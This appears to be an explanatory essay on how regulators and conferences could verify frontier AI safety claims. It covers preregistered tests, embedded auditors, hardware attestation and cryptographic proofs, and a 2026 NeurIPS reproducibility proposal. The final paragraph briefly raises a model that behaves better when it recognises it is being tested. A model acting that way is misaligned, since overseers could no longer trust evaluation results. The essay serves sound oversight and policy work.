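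Registration would probably take a few hours of staff time per test. Leading medical journals have required it for clinical trials since 2005, but it is uncommon for AI safety tests. Nobody can register an incident in advance, but companies can register which records they would save and whom they would call after one. Before they read the transcripts, investigators can register what they will count as evidence.

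An independent witness can confirm events that nobody can repeat. An embedded auditor, for example, might watch staff decide to release a model and then write notes the same day. Those notes would be better evidence than an interview six months later. Witnesses are especially useful when their interests differ. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, would have had to collude to produce false logs that agreed about when the attack ended.

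People already do this work, but there are few of them and it is expensive. Six auditors would cost $1.8 million a year, assuming $300,000 each. A witness can also miss or misunderstand things. The METR and Redwood investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The interviews helped the investigators understand how the company had put the data together, but the researchers were still trying to understand the incident themselves.

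### Proof from hardware and cryptography

Hardware attestation could help regulators detect when a developer has changed a model without announcing it. A protected processor calculates a hash of the software and the model it has loaded, then signs it with a key built into the chip. If the hash matches the one the auditor recorded, the regulator has good evidence that the same model produced the answer. But the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the signature doesn't show what other models the company was running elsewhere.

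Some data-centre chips already support attestation, and researchers have proposed using it to produce a signed record of each action an agent takes. This may require only modest extra computing, but the company has to set up every server correctly and give the regulator a way to check the signatures. The method isn't yet proven for monitoring frontier systems, and neither are the secure enclaves that auditors have tried with small models.

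In principle, a developer can use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights or relying on a trusted chip. But producing the proof usually takes far more computation than running the model, which makes the method impractical for long agent runs. A regulator that wants better evidence soon would get more from saved checkpoints, hashes and protected logs.

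### The proposal for NeurIPS

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, should ask for evidence that others can reproduce. They argue that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A paper on an ordinary benchmark may come with its code and data, while a claim that a model can't help make biological weapons may come with only a short description of the testing.

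Their standard would apply when a paper uses its results to argue that a frontier model is safe enough, below a dangerous threshold or fit for release. It would also cover any paper that tests such a model for certain dangerous abilities, even if the paper reports finding none. Authors would have to list each safety claim, the materials needed to check it, and the version of the system they tested. They would also have to state whether they tested the system offline or in real use, which safeguards were on, and what uncertainty remained.

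| Level of disclosure | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | The same kinds of material to confidential reviewers, with a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

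The proposal borrows from the Association for Computing Machinery, whose badges show whether a paper's materials are available, reviewed or validated. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist for authors. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review the confidential evidence for at most five papers. From the third year, accepted papers would carry labels, and authors who claimed confidentiality in bad faith could have their papers rejected.

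Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that some safety tests are too dangerous to publish, and they reply that confidential review deals with most of these cases. Another is that reviewers might leak secrets or favour a company, so the panel would keep access logs, serve fixed terms and exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years. These safeguards are sensible, but the field is so small that the last one might exclude many of the people best able to judge the evidence.

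Another objection is that a repeatable test may not resemble real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that authors would have to state the difference, which would make the uncertainty easier to trace. This is true, but stating the difference wouldn't remove the 5-point bias in the earlier example.

The most serious objections are that AI companies don't need a conference's approval and might publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but regulators mostly rely on system cards and risk reports, which companies publish themselves. The proposal would therefore have more effect if regulators required the same list of claims and materials in those documents.

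Regulators should be careful about copying the three levels. In a made-up example, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat 90 days of monitoring a released model as background only. Nobody can repeat those 90 days. But if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, records of how it treated real users may be more informative than a test that anyone can rerun. A regulator could ask the developer to protect the monitoring logs from tampering and let a second auditor reanalyse them confidentially.
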